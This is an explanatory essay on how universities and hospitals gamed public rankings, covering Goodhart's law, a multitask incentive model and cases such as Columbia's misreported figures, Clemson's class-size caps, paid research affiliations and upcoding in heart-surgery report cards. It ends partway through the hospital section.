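# How universities and hospitals gamed public rankings, and what it implies for AI leaderboards

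## What do public rankings measure, and what counts as gaming them?

A public ranking orders institutions or products by a published score. Magazines, newspapers and governments have ranked universities and hospitals for decades, and researchers and companies now rank artificial intelligence (AI) models in much the same way, on leaderboards. Applicants, patients and software buyers consult rankings because they cannot inspect every college, surgeon or model themselves. A high place therefore brings students, patients, customers and money, which gives everyone on the list a reason to raise their score in the easiest way, and that often isn't by getting better.

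### How a quality becomes a number

Rankers cannot observe good teaching or safe surgery directly, so they count things that tend to go along with them, such as graduation rates or patient death rates. These counts are called proxy measures, and they can differ widely from the quality they stand for. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, retell the case of a statistical model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records showed who had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

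Most rankings fold several proxies into a composite score. The ranker puts each measure $x$ on a common scale, multiplies it by a weight $w$ and adds up the results:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

The weights are editorial choices, since no fact about universities determines how many points of graduation rate should count as much as one point of reputation. New weights can alter the rankings even when the universities have not changed.

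The best-known American university ranking, from U.S. News & World Report, combines up to 17 measures, including graduation rates, faculty resources and a survey in which college administrators rate one another's institutions. Hospital report cards usually have fewer parts. New York State's reports on heart surgery, for example, list death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were before surgery. On an AI leaderboard, a model's score may be the share of test questions it answers correctly. On the leaderboard Arena, it is a rating that the operator computes from users' votes between two anonymous answers.

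The 2027 edition of the U.S. News ranking covers nearly 1,700 institutions (Williams, 2026, *These are the top colleges, universities in the 2027 U.S. News rankings*). In the 2026 edition, a survey of administrators made up 20% of the total score, and UCLA's survey score fell from 4.4 to 4.3 (UCLA Alumni, *UCLA’s no. 2 public school ranking*). The core weights stayed the same that year (WHDH, *MIT, Harvard in the top 5 of U.S. News 2026 Best Colleges*). Stable weights make one year comparable with the next and also let a college plan several years of spending around them.

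Colleges supply some of the data used to rank them, and they stand to gain from what they report. *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* (Kelchen, 2023), written by the data editor of a rival ranking, describes how U.S. News moved most of its measures to other sources after a scandal over Columbia University's figures. U.S. News still relied mainly on colleges' own reports for faculty salaries, the full-time share of the faculty and the student-to-faculty ratio. It also based a fifth of the score on a survey of administrators. Kelchen wrote that college leaders have long given dubious ratings or marked rivals down, and that the survey's response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 30.8% in 2023.

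### Goodhart's law

The general problem is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly. Each set targets for a measure of the money supply, generally the one that had been most steadily related to national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (2015), in *Goodhart's law*, grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. He describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

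The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, also complained that audits of higher education focus less on students' education than on what the institution provides for it. Faculty salaries and class sizes are examples of such provision.

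Taken literally, Strathern's wording is too strong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when it holds. They write the measure $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Then they ask how well $M$ still tracks $G$ among the top scorers. If goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed (bell-shaped), the correlation fades extremely slowly, and picking high scorers remains a decent way to find good candidates. If very large discrepancies are more common than the bell curve allows, the top of the list can fill up with candidates whose scores are mostly error. Selecting still harder on the measure is then useless (a "weak" Goodhart's law) or harmful (a "strong" one). Their rough rule for this case is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49%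 can be counterproductive, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Nobody cheats in that model; the discrepancies already exist, and the damage comes from selection. But the notation can also define gaming compactly. An institution can raise $M$ by raising $G$, which is improvement, or by raising $\xi$, which is gaming, because the published score rises without a matching gain in the quality it stands for. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose taxonomy Thomas and Uminsky summarise, call doing this deliberately "adversarial" Goodhart. Their other three variants need no bad faith: ordinary error in the proxy, a relationship that changes at the extremes, and a proxy that is correlated with the goal without causing it.

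### Where the effort goes

People who mean well can still let $\xi$ grow, and an economic model from 1991 explains why. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, take up the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The employer pays a bonus $\alpha_1$ for each point of measured result, and the teacher keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. From the employer's side, the best bonus is

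$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the test. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises. $C_{12}$ is positive when work on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, as when both must fit into the same hours. The numerator then shrinks, because some of the extra time the teacher spends on basic skills to earn the bonus is taken from thinking, which nobody measures. The best bonus therefore falls, and can be zero or negative.

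Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme case, using the example of a builder remodeling a house. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, and the builder can shift effort freely between them and punctuality, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. A fixed wage works better, even if the builder does not mind risk.

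The result depends on the builder being willing to do some good work without a bonus. It also depends on how the tasks interact. When two tasks help each other, so that $C_{12}$ is negative, rewarding the measured one is good for both, so the model isn't a general case against publishing scores. A ranked college is in a worse position than the employer in the model because its president can't set the bonus to zero. The ranker picks the weights, and the applicants supply the reward.

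In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied American law schools under the U.S. News ranking, largely by interviewing the people who run them. They use "reactivity" to mean that people change what they do because someone is measuring them. Schools moved money toward whatever the ranking counted, and staff in admissions and career services came to see their jobs in terms of the numbers they had to deliver. The rankings were also partly self-fulfilling. Last year's rank influenced survey respondents' opinions this year and steered strong applicants toward slightly higher-placed schools, so a trivial difference could grow into a real one. The interviews are good evidence of how administrators reasoned, but much weaker evidence on whether graduates became worse lawyers. They also reveal a change that the economic model leaves out. In the model,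 the teacher reallocates hours without changing their idea of good teaching, whereas in the law schools the idea of a good school shifted too, and that shift would probably outlast a change in the ranking's weights.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to game a ranking can be. A college teaches 200 classes, of which 100 have fewer than 20 students, 38 have exactly 21, and 62 have more. A ranker bases 10% of its overall score on the share of classes with fewer than 20 students and 20% on the graduation rate, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The college has $60,000 to spend.

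A university could coach the lecturers who teach its large courses. Suppose this raises results on a common exam by 2 points for 1,600 students and eventually raises the graduation rate by one percentage point. Or it could cap its 38 classes of 21 students at 19. That would displace 76 students, who would fill four new classes of 19 at $15,000 each. All 798 students would then be in classes of 19, and suppose each gains half a point on the same exam.

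| | Coaching lecturers | Capping classes at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Learning (students × exam points) | 1,600 × 2 = 3,200 | 798 × 0.5 = 399 |
| Change in the measure | Graduation rate up 1 point | Share of small classes up from 50% to 69.6% |
| Gain in composite score | 0.2 | About 2.0 |
| When the gain shows | After several years | Next edition |

Coaching improves learning eight times as much as the cap does, but the cap raises the score about ten times as much as coaching, and sooner. A dean could choose the cap without being cynical, because it does help students a little and the trustees will see the result next autumn.

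### Six kinds of gaming

False reporting means that an institution supplies untrue information. The simplest case is a wrong figure in a data form. It also includes an administrator rating a rival lower on a reputation survey than they believe it deserves.

Reclassification puts the same facts into a category that scores better. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds, an example Thomas and Uminsky take from a study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood. The form that matters most for hospital scores is upcoding, which means recording patients as sicker than a neutral coder would. It becomes false reporting where the rules leave no room for judgement.

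An institution can also choose who is counted. A surgeon who turns away the riskiest patients will have a lower death rate. Critics raised this worry about New York's heart surgery reports. A college can admit its weaker applicants in a term that the ranker ignores. This differs from relabelling because it changes how people are treated, or whether they are treated at all.

Selective reporting means publishing the favourable results and withholding the others. Every published figure may be correct, but the selection can still mislead, even when the results differ only by chance. A lab that tests ten equally good versions of an AI model and publishes only the best result will overstate the model's performance, on average, by about one and a half times the typical measurement error.

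Narrow effort toward the measure, the behaviour in the Holmstrom and Milgrom model, is real work on what is measured at the expense of what is not. Drilling pupils in the format of a test is the classic case. Such effort is common and hard to police because it needs no false statement. Giving pupils the answers is a different behaviour, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught doing that in 1989 to improve a performance rating.

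Instead of manipulating data, institutions can pressure the ranker to change its rules, either by lobbying for a more favourable formula or by threatening to withhold their figures. Kelchen judged U.S. News "really vulnerable" to a boycott by graduate programmes and interpreted its new use of outside citation data as a way to reduce that risk. Rankers can also put pressure on institutions. In 2023 U.S. News began to discard the survey ratings of colleges that had sent in no statistics. Rankers may also be lenient without much persuasion. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that people are meeting it, and may hold back from acting against manipulation they see. Open criticism of a bad measure is not gaming, even when the critic would gain from a change.

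### Where improvement ends

The class-size cap is a hard case because it raises both $G$ and $\xi$. Students learn a little more, but the score rises far more than that gain justifies. In the worked example, the cap adds about 200 units of learning for each point of score, compared with 16,000 for coaching. Most of the gain in score is therefore gaming, but a small part is improvement. The college hasn't lied or broken any rules. Much of the fault lies in the cut-off at 20. If the ranker had scored average class size instead, having two fewer students per class would barely have changed the score.

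The verdict is harsher if the college caps the 38 classes at 19, opens no new ones, and moves the 76 displaced students into the 62 larger classes. The share of small classes still rises to 69%, at no cost to the college. Some students now have slightly smaller classes, but those in the large classes have even larger ones. The published figure is as accurate as before. An outsider could not tell the two colleges apart from that figure alone, although a cluster of classes with exactly 19 students would show that both had been aiming for the cutoff. Thomas and Uminsky call such clustering a threshold effect and list it among the known responses to Soviet production targets.

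Institutions can also game a ranking by choosing which data to submit. In 2023, when a college declined to send U.S. News its faculty figures, U.S. News used federal data that were a year older and defined faculty more broadly. Kelchen was willing to bet that research offices around the country were working out which source gave them an advantage. Choosing a source for that reason is a mild, legal form of gaming. A missing figure is weak evidence of gaming by itself, however, because colleges omit data for different reasons. UCLA has no SAT or ACT scores in its ranking because the University of California stopped using them in admissions, whereas another college might collect the scores and withhold them after a bad year.

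Sometimes a score should rise even though nothing has improved. A hospital that fails to record its patients' diabetes looks worse than it is, and its adjusted death rate falls when it starts recording the illness. Patients are no better off, but the old score was too low, so the correction moves $M$ closer to $G$. The hospital is upcoding only if it records diagnoses that the patients' charts don't support.

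When pupils or AI models practice the kind of task that a test contains, they can build a skill that carries over to other work, or one that disappears when the format changes. The score alone doesn't show which they have learned, so evaluators have to test them on different tasks that require the same ability.

Motive is harder to establish. Two deans may impose the same cap, one to help students and the other to raise the ranking, and most deans would probably admit to both motives. Gaming can be identified without knowing the motive, by comparing the change in the score with the change in the quality it is supposed to measure. An accusation of deception requires evidence that someone knowingly gave a false or misleading account.

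## How did universities climb the rankings?

Columbia University has admitted giving U.S. News wrong figures, but it has not admitted that anyone meant to deceive. The case is unusually well documented because a Columbia professor rebuilt the figures from public records. Other universities climbed without reporting anything false. Their managers studied the ranking formula and moved money, staff and student places toward whatever it rewarded.

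### Columbia's figures

U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th among national universities in 1988. In the edition of September 2021, Columbia tied for second with Harvard and MIT, behind only Princeton. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wanted to know how it had climbed. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he compared what the university had told U.S. News with what it had published elsewhere.

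Columbia's class sizes took the most work to check. Nearly all leading American universities publish a Common Data Set, a standard form with figures on admissions, classes and faculty, but Columbia kept its own private. Thaddeus instead copied the enrolment of every class into a spreadsheet from old pages of Columbia's online directory, saved by the Internet Archive. U.S. News counts only classes with at least one undergraduate, and the directory doesn't show which those are. Thaddeus therefore calculated the share of classes with fewer than 20 students twice, once without the 939 graduate-level classes that undergraduates might have taken and once with all of them. The true share probably lay between the two results, 62.7% and 66.9%. Columbia had reported 82.5%, the highest figure of any university in the top 100.

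| Measure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's figure | Thaddeus's figure | Columbia's correction, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 8% for all class-size figures | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | None announced |
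| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 | None announced |

Spending counted for more than most of these, since 10% of the score depended on financial resources per student. Columbia told the federal government that it had spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its financial statements for that year show about $2.1 billion for instruction and educational administration, plus $1.2 billion for patient care at its medical centre. The two accounts have the same total, to the dollar, but patient care does not appear in the government version. Thaddeus concluded that Columbia had reported much of its patient care spending as instruction. This helped in the ranking because U.S. News counted instruction in full but counted research spending only in proportion to the share of students who were undergraduates, about a third at Columbia.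 New York University, which also runs hospitals, kept patient care out of its instruction figure.

Columbia at first stood by its numbers. Byrne (2022) reported in *Columbia Claims It Deserves Its No. 2 Rank* that the university said Thaddeus's results were bound to differ because the class directory he used was not the registrar's official record. Columbia also argued that spending on patient care counted as instruction because the doctors who provide the care may be training students at the same time. The second argument has some merit, since medical students do learn at the bedside, but it doesn't explain why Columbia described the same money as patient care in its financial statements.

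On June 30, Boyce (2022) announced in *Provost Mary Boyce's Statement Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* that Columbia would send no data that year while it reviewed its methods. U.S. News withdrew the university's rank in July. On September 9, Columbia University (2022) conceded in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* that "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" had inflated its figures for class size and faculty degrees. The new class-size figure was worse than Thaddeus's estimate, although it covered a later term. On degrees, Columbia said it had applied its own requirements for faculty posts instead of the standard definitions. It did not concede the point about patient care.

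Days later U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th. Columbia had submitted no data for the new edition, so the fall of 16 places is a poor measure of how much the wrong figures had raised its rank. U.S. News ranks colleges even when they submit no data, as TaxProf Blog (2022) noted. Thaddeus thought the new position was as meaningless as the old one, and called the rankings "bogus," as quoted in Hetzner's *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions over sky-high value* (2022). In June 2023 the university stopped submitting undergraduate data for good. In its *Announcement From the University Regarding U.S. News and World Report's Undergraduate Survey* (2023), it cited the outsized influence of rankings on applicants and the difficulty of fitting three undergraduate schools into one submission. U.S. News still ranks Columbia, and placed it 15th in the 2026 edition, according to The Cornell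 Review's *Cornell Ranks 12th in U.S. News 2026 Rankings*.

Two former students had meanwhile sued, arguing that Columbia had broken a New York consumer protection law and its contract with students, who they said had paid a premium for an education they did not get (TaxProf Blog's *Former Students Sue Columbia, Say They Were Misled By Misreporting Of Data*, 2022). On June 30, 2025 the parties filed a preliminary $9 million settlement, subject to a judge's approval (Reuters' *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News*, 2025). It covers about 22,000 people who studied there between 2016 and 2022. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) estimates that if all of them applied, each would get about $273 after legal fees, compared with the $65,000 that a year's tuition cost in 2022. Columbia expressed regret but did not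 formally admit wrongdoing, and nobody faced a criminal case like the one that sent a former dean of Temple University's business school to prison.

Columbia's class-size reports broke U.S. News's written instructions. Nothing prevented this, because U.S. News did not audit the data universities submitted and Columbia withheld the form that outsiders could have used to check its class sizes. Some of the other disputed figures are less clear-cut. Thaddeus found that all ten of the top-ranked universities appeared to leave graduate students out of their student-faculty ratios, against the guidelines, so a university that followed the rule would have looked worse than its competitors.

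### Clemson and Northeastern

Clemson University in South Carolina rose from 38th to 22nd among public universities between 2001 and 2008. Its president had vowed on arrival to reach the top 20. In June 2009, Catherine Watt, who had run Clemson's data office until 2006, told a conference of university data staff how it had climbed. Inside Higher Ed reported gasps from the audience.

The easiest method was to adjust class sizes around the ranking's cut-offs, as in the worked example above. Clemson trimmed classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19, and let a class of 55 grow to 70. U.S. News had cut-offs at 20 and 50, so a class already over 50 could grow without hurting the score. Pope (2009), in *Clemson official*, found that the share of Clemson's classes with fewer than 20 students rose from 22% in the 2004 edition to 48% four years later. No rule forbade this. It cost the university little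 where the extra students went into large lectures, but otherwise keeping classes small required more teachers. The student newspaper The Tiger reported that Clemson held many classes at 19 for years, but that some departments had to exceed the cap in 2021–22, when a pandemic hiring freeze left the university short of staff.

Clemson also raised the average faculty pay it reported by about $20,000. Part of the increase was real raises, funded largely by higher tuition. The rest came from including benefits, which U.S. News required and Clemson had been leaving out. Including them corrected the earlier reports, just as a hospital corrects its records when it starts recording its patients' diabetes.

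Legal ways of raising the alumni giving rate can be close to falsifying records. U.S. News scored the percentage of alumni who gave, whatever the amount, so Clemson asked its graduates for at least $5 each, and its donors each year were real. Albion College in Michigan took a single $30 gift from a graduating senior and recorded it as $6 a year for five years, including four later years in which nobody made the recorded gift. Market Design (2009) repeats the Albion case from The Wall Street Journal.

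Watt said many of the changes had helped students. The graduation rate rose from 72% to 78%, and 89% of freshmen returned for a second year, up from 82%. But Clemson had also more or less stopped admitting freshmen outside the top third of their high school class, and students from the top third would probably have graduated at higher rates anywhere. Fewer than 10% of its undergraduates were the first in their family to attend college. Watt conceded that Clemson, a public university in a poor state, had "favored merit over access".

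Neither Clemson nor Watt disputed the class sizes. Clemson called the reported remarks "outrageous" and denied that rankings drove all its decisions or that it reported salaries to U.S. News differently. Watt then complained that journalists had missed the point of her talk, and said she regretted any suggestion of illegal activity.

Northeastern University in Boston climbed the U.S. News rankings from 162nd in 1996 to 42nd in 2014. Boston Magazine's *How to Game the College Rankings* (2014) described a "single-minded focus on just one list". Richard Freeland, president from 1996 to 2006, had researchers at the university work out the U.S. News formula, according to Higher Ed Dive. He hired faculty to make classes smaller, then lowered the caps on many of them to 19 students "just to make sure", as quoted in Legally Sociable's *Northeastern University moved up 113 spots in the USN&WR rankings*.

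Northeastern's motive was at first survival, because it charged private tuition and Freeland feared that a badly ranked college would lose applicants to the cheaper public university across town. In WBUR's *How Northeastern Cracked The Code To The U.S. News College Ranking System* (2014), Max Kutner, who wrote the magazine's investigation, said that former colleagues saw the project turn into an obsession. Kutner still rather admired it, since so many other colleges were misreporting their data. More faculty and better facilities were expensive, but they are worth having. It is harder to defend capping classes at 19 students and seeking applications that the college would mostly reject. Northeastern adopted the Common Application, a form that students can send to many colleges at once, and dropped the SAT requirement for foreign applicants. Both changes brought in more applications, which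 made the college's admission rate look more selective.

### Low marks for rivals

Watt's most damaging claim was that Clemson officials rated every programme but their own below average in the reputation survey, which then made up 25% of the score. The university released the ballots, which only partly supported her, because its administrators had not all voted the same way. But the president, James Barker, had given the top mark, "strong", to Clemson alone and had rated half of the national universities "marginal" (Washington Examiner's *Clemson president gives low grade to other schools* (2009)). Clemson ranked 61st among national universities. Barker said he sincerely thought its undergraduate experience was the best in the country.

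Because the survey asks for opinions, nobody can prove that a ballot is dishonest, so lying carries little risk. A single dishonest ballot also has very little effect. If 500 people rate a university on a five-point scale and one of them gives it a 2 instead of a 4, the average falls by 0.004. U.S. News also discards some of the highest and lowest ratings, and its data chief, Robert Morse, was confident that strategic voting had no meaningful effect. But discarding outliers works less well when many voters mark down the same rivals, because a low mark is then no longer an outlier. Watt was sure that her president was not the only one marking down rivals. Other ballots that came to light looked more careless than strategic. The provost of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had rated 260 of 262 institutions "adequate", according to an Inside Higher Ed report excerpted by UBC Blogs.

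Coordinated voting is a bigger danger. *Gaming the Metrics?* (Meho, 2025) reports that Times Higher Education, a British magazine with its own world ranking, uncovered a voting syndicate of 21 Arab universities. The magazine neutralised their votes but kept all 21 in the ranking.

### Students outside the statistics

Columbia's graduation rate was accurate but misleading, because U.S. News counted only students who had started their degrees there. Over 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates in the fall of 2020 were transfers. Among students who arrived in 2012–13, 96% of non-transfers graduated within six years, compared with 85% of transfers. Thaddeus calculated that counting both groups would lower the rate to 92% and drop Columbia from 6th to 26th on that measure. Graduation rates made up 22.6% of the overall U.S. News score.

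Columbia broke no rule here, and transfer places can be useful. In California, they give community college students a route to a degree. But transfers at Columbia tended to get less generous financial aid, and the university could neglect them without hurting its rank.

The Common Data Set asks for the test scores of first-year students who enrol in the fall, so a college can keep weaker applicants' scores out of its average, and still collect their tuition, by offering them a place from January. This is also within the rules, and colleges have an innocent reason to do it, because students who go abroad or drop out leave empty beds in the spring. An outsider would need the January entrants' scores to tell whether a college was filling beds or keeping low scores out of its average.

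U.S. News scored law schools partly on the share of graduates employed nine months after graduation, and for years it counted a short temporary job the same as a permanent one. A school could improve its figure by hiring its own unemployed graduates shortly before the count. David Segal reported in The New York Times in 2011 that Georgetown's law school had offered temporary work in its admissions office to graduates who were still looking for jobs, starting shortly before the February count. Georgetown said it had not counted the people it hired as employed. A school that did count them could have raised its figure for a few weeks' wages. The figure would have been correct under the definition at the time, but it would have badly misled applicants deciding whether to borrow for a law degree. Longer fellowships, in which a school pays a graduate to work for a court or a charity, are less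 clear-cut because some lead to permanent jobs.

### Paying for highly cited researchers

The main global rankings rely more on research than on class sizes. The Shanghai ranking, one of the most influential, gives a university credit for each of its researchers on a list of the world's most highly cited scientists, published first by Thomson Reuters and now by Clarivate. Few people are on the list, so one extra name can lift a university more than 100 places, according to SIRIS Academic, the consultancy that published *The affiliation game of Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions*.

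In 2011 the journal Science described an offer from King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah to Robert Kirshner, a Harvard astrophysicist. He would receive $72,000 a year for supervising a research group and spending a week or two on campus (Farrell, *Cash for Citations?*, 2011). The visit was flexible, but Kirshner had to add the university as a second affiliation on the list of highly cited researchers. Jonathan Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Davis, received a similar offer and posted the correspondence, which was signed by a "Highly Cited Program Manager" (Eisen, *Some notes on "Citations for Sale" about King Abdulaziz University*). The Daily Californian's *Citations for Sale* (2014) reported that Eisen would also have had to put the university's name on some papers.

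The programme raised King Abdulaziz University's count of highly cited researchers. Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* reported that the university had 163 once second affiliations were included, more than any institution except the University of California system. At Kirshner's rate, 150 such contracts would cost just under $11 million a year. The list allowed second affiliations, so the arrangement broke none of its rules, and the researchers had not hidden their main employers.

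The Shanghai ranking then stopped counting second affiliations, but researchers got around the change, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. An affiliation now helped the paying university only if the researcher listed it as their main employer, which is untrue for someone with a full-time post elsewhere. Rafael Luque, a chemist and full-time civil servant at the University of Córdoba in Spain, listed King Saud University in Riyadh as the main employer. Córdoba suspended Luque without pay for 13 years, which prompted SIRIS Academic's *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* (2023). SIRIS calculated that the false entry had lowered Córdoba by about 150 places in the Shanghai ranking, El País reported. The new rule therefore led researchers to replace a legal practice with a false statement, which also hurt their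 real employer's ranking.

King Saud University also offered Dutch professors $70,000 a year plus €50,000 for research (NL Times, *University in Saudi Arabia woos top scientists at Dutch universities*, 2023). After the publicity, the number of listed researchers at Saudi institutions fell from 109 to 76 in one year.

### Mass publication and self-citation

A paper usually counts for every university its authors list, however little anyone there contributed. A university can therefore multiply its output by recruiting prolific co-authors or by persuading researchers elsewhere to list it as an affiliation. Lokman Meho, of the American University of Beirut, looked for signs of this among the 1,000 universities that published the most in 2023–24. Output at 98 of them had grown by more than 140% since 2018–19, compared with 28% worldwide.

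Fast growth can be legitimate, so Meho checked who was leading the research. In most fields, the first author does most of the work and the corresponding author takes responsibility for it. At 16 of the 98 universities, the share of papers with a first author from the university had dropped by more than 35%, and the share with a corresponding author from the university by more than 15%. Meho found two more using a second database. Nine of the 18 are in Saudi Arabia, seven in India, and one each in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates. The Lebanese American University's output rose from 576 papers to 5,804, while its first-author share fell from 57% to 18%.

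The number of researchers at these universities who published at least 40 papers in a year also rose from 29 to 392, while the number elsewhere only doubled. The universities' median self-citation rate was 6.0%, compared with 3.5–4.0% in the comparison groups, and they also cited one another. On average, a university in the group had 17 institutions that each supplied at least 1% of the citations to its most-cited papers, and more than half of those institutions were also in the group. The number of the 18 universities in the Shanghai top 1,000 rose from one in 2018–19 to nine by 2024.

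Meho picked these universities because their authorship shares had fallen sharply, so the drop cannot count as a finding. It also does not always appear in both databases. The University of Ha'il qualified on one, but on the other its first-author share fell only from 53% to 50%. The self-citation and retractions are better evidence, since neither was a criterion for selection. Journals retracted 154 of the papers that the Saveetha Institute in India published in 2022–23, compared with one from 2018–19. However, 16 of the 18 universities reduced the share of their papers in journals that the big databases later dropped for poor standards. Saveetha cut its share from over 75% to 8%.

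Whether anyone broke a rule depends on who did the work, which can't be determined from publication counts. Listing someone as an author who made no real contribution violates the authorship standards of medical journals. Meho cites a 2018 study in which 70% of extremely prolific authors admitted to falling short of those standards in over a quarter of their papers. Authors may list two employers if both jobs are real. Meho describes his own study as diagnostic and says the anomalies it found are not proof of misconduct.

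Universities can also lose these gains quickly. Taif University in Saudi Arabia published 480 articles in 2018, 4,673 in 2022 and 2,356 in 2023. Its position in the Shanghai ranking fell from the 201–300 band to 401–500 within a year.

### The Research Integrity Risk Index

Meho turned two of these warning signs into a score for any university, the Research Integrity Risk Index or RI². In the June 2025 edition it was

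$$\mathrm{RI}^2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r}{26.82} + \frac{d}{15.35}\right)$$

where $r$ is the number of retractions per 1,000 articles and $d$ is the percentage of articles in journals that the databases Scopus or Web of Science have dropped. The two divisors are the highest values among the 1,000 reference universities. A score of 0.252 or more, the level of the worst 5% of them, earns a "Red Flag". Seventeen of Meho's 18 universities got one, but the index grew out of the study of those same 18, so this is a weak test of it. Applied more widely, it flagged 124 institutions, a quarter of them in India (Pesquisa FAPESP).

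Indonesian universities objected. In *Flawed Metrics, Damaging Outcomes*, Iqhrammullah, Rampengan and colleagues (2025) complain that the index red-flags five of the country's leading universities. They argue that a retraction can show that a journal is correcting its record properly, that databases drop journals without clear reasons, and that researchers with little money publish in cheap local journals, which are more likely to be dropped. Universitas Sebelas Maret attributed its flag to old publications in discontinued journals. In The Jakarta Post's *What the RI flags might really be telling us* (2025), an academic at another flagged university wrote that they were shocked, having seen only rigorous procedures there, but wondered whether those procedures could still detect the problem.

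The arithmetic supports part of the complaint. A university with no retractions gets a red flag once 7.8% of its articles are in dropped journals. Retractions alone would trigger one only at about 13.6 per 1,000 articles, six times the world average. Iqhrammullah and colleagues suggest giving retractions 70% of the weight, but that might not clear their most extreme example, Bina Nusantara University. With over 17% of its articles in dropped journals, it would still score about 0.3, though the new weights would also move the threshold. Their other argument, that the flagged universities do well in the SCImago ranking, is weak because high research output is what Meho suspects some universities of inflating.

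Meho also has an interest in the matter. His employer, the American University of Beirut, serves as a well-behaved comparator in the study and competes with the Lebanese American University in the same city. Anyone with access to the databases can check the counts, but Meho alone chose the indicators and cut-offs.

The RI² website calls the index "diagnostic, not punitive" and says that a flag is not an accusation (American University of Beirut). The current version adds self-citation, and a trial version from February 2026 also tracks citations to retracted papers. Leiden Madtrics' *When Impact Signals Become Noisy* states that RI² "is not a ranking", yet the website invites visitors to look up institutional rankings, and *From Risk to Resilience* (Meho, 2025) gives universities a guide to improving their standing. Some universities will now manage their RI² score too. A university can lower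 its score by steering its staff away from dubious journals, which would be an improvement, but it can also game the score by fighting the retraction of bad papers.

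## How did hospitals improve their published scores?

Hospitals, unlike universities, could influence the correction that rankers make before comparing them. Sicker patients die more often, so a fair comparison of death rates has to allow for how ill each hospital's patients were to begin with, and most of that information comes from the hospitals.

### Risk adjustment

New York State has collected data on every heart bypass operation in its hospitals since the late 1980s. In a bypass, a surgeon grafts a vessel around a blocked artery. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe the reporting system. Each hospital reports whether the patient died there and which of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, the patient already had. A statistical model turns those conditions into a probability of death. Adding up the probabilities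 for all of a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, and the published figure is

$$\text{risk-adjusted mortality} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}} \times \text{state average}$$

Suppose a hospital does 500 bypass operations and 15 of the patients die. The model expected 12 deaths, and the state average is 2.5%. The hospital's published rate is 15/12 × 2.5%, or 3.1%, so it looks about a quarter worse than average. It could improve that figure in several ways without operating any better:

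| What the hospital does | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 12 | 3.1% |
| Records lung disease in 150 more patients, which adds 2 points to each one's predicted risk | 15 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Turns away 10 patients whose true risk is 30% but whose predicted risk is 15% | 12 | 10.5 | 2.9% |
| Discharges 3 dying patients, who die elsewhere | 12 | 12 | 2.5% |

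If the patients in the second row don't have lung disease, the hospital is upcoding. Its rating rises from poor to average even though the same number of patients die. Upcoding also makes honest hospitals look worse. When the state fits its model to all the hospitals' results together, expected deaths across the state add up to actual deaths, so if other hospitals exaggerate how sick their patients are, an honest hospital's expected deaths fall.

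Risk adjustment is rough even when hospitals keep honest records. Shahian, Normand and colleagues (2001) argued in *Cardiac surgery report cards comprehensive review and statistical critique* that every existing method was substantially imprecise, and that report cards misled the public about their accuracy. The problem is worst for surgeons with few cases, because one or two deaths can decide their results.

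### Recording sicker patients

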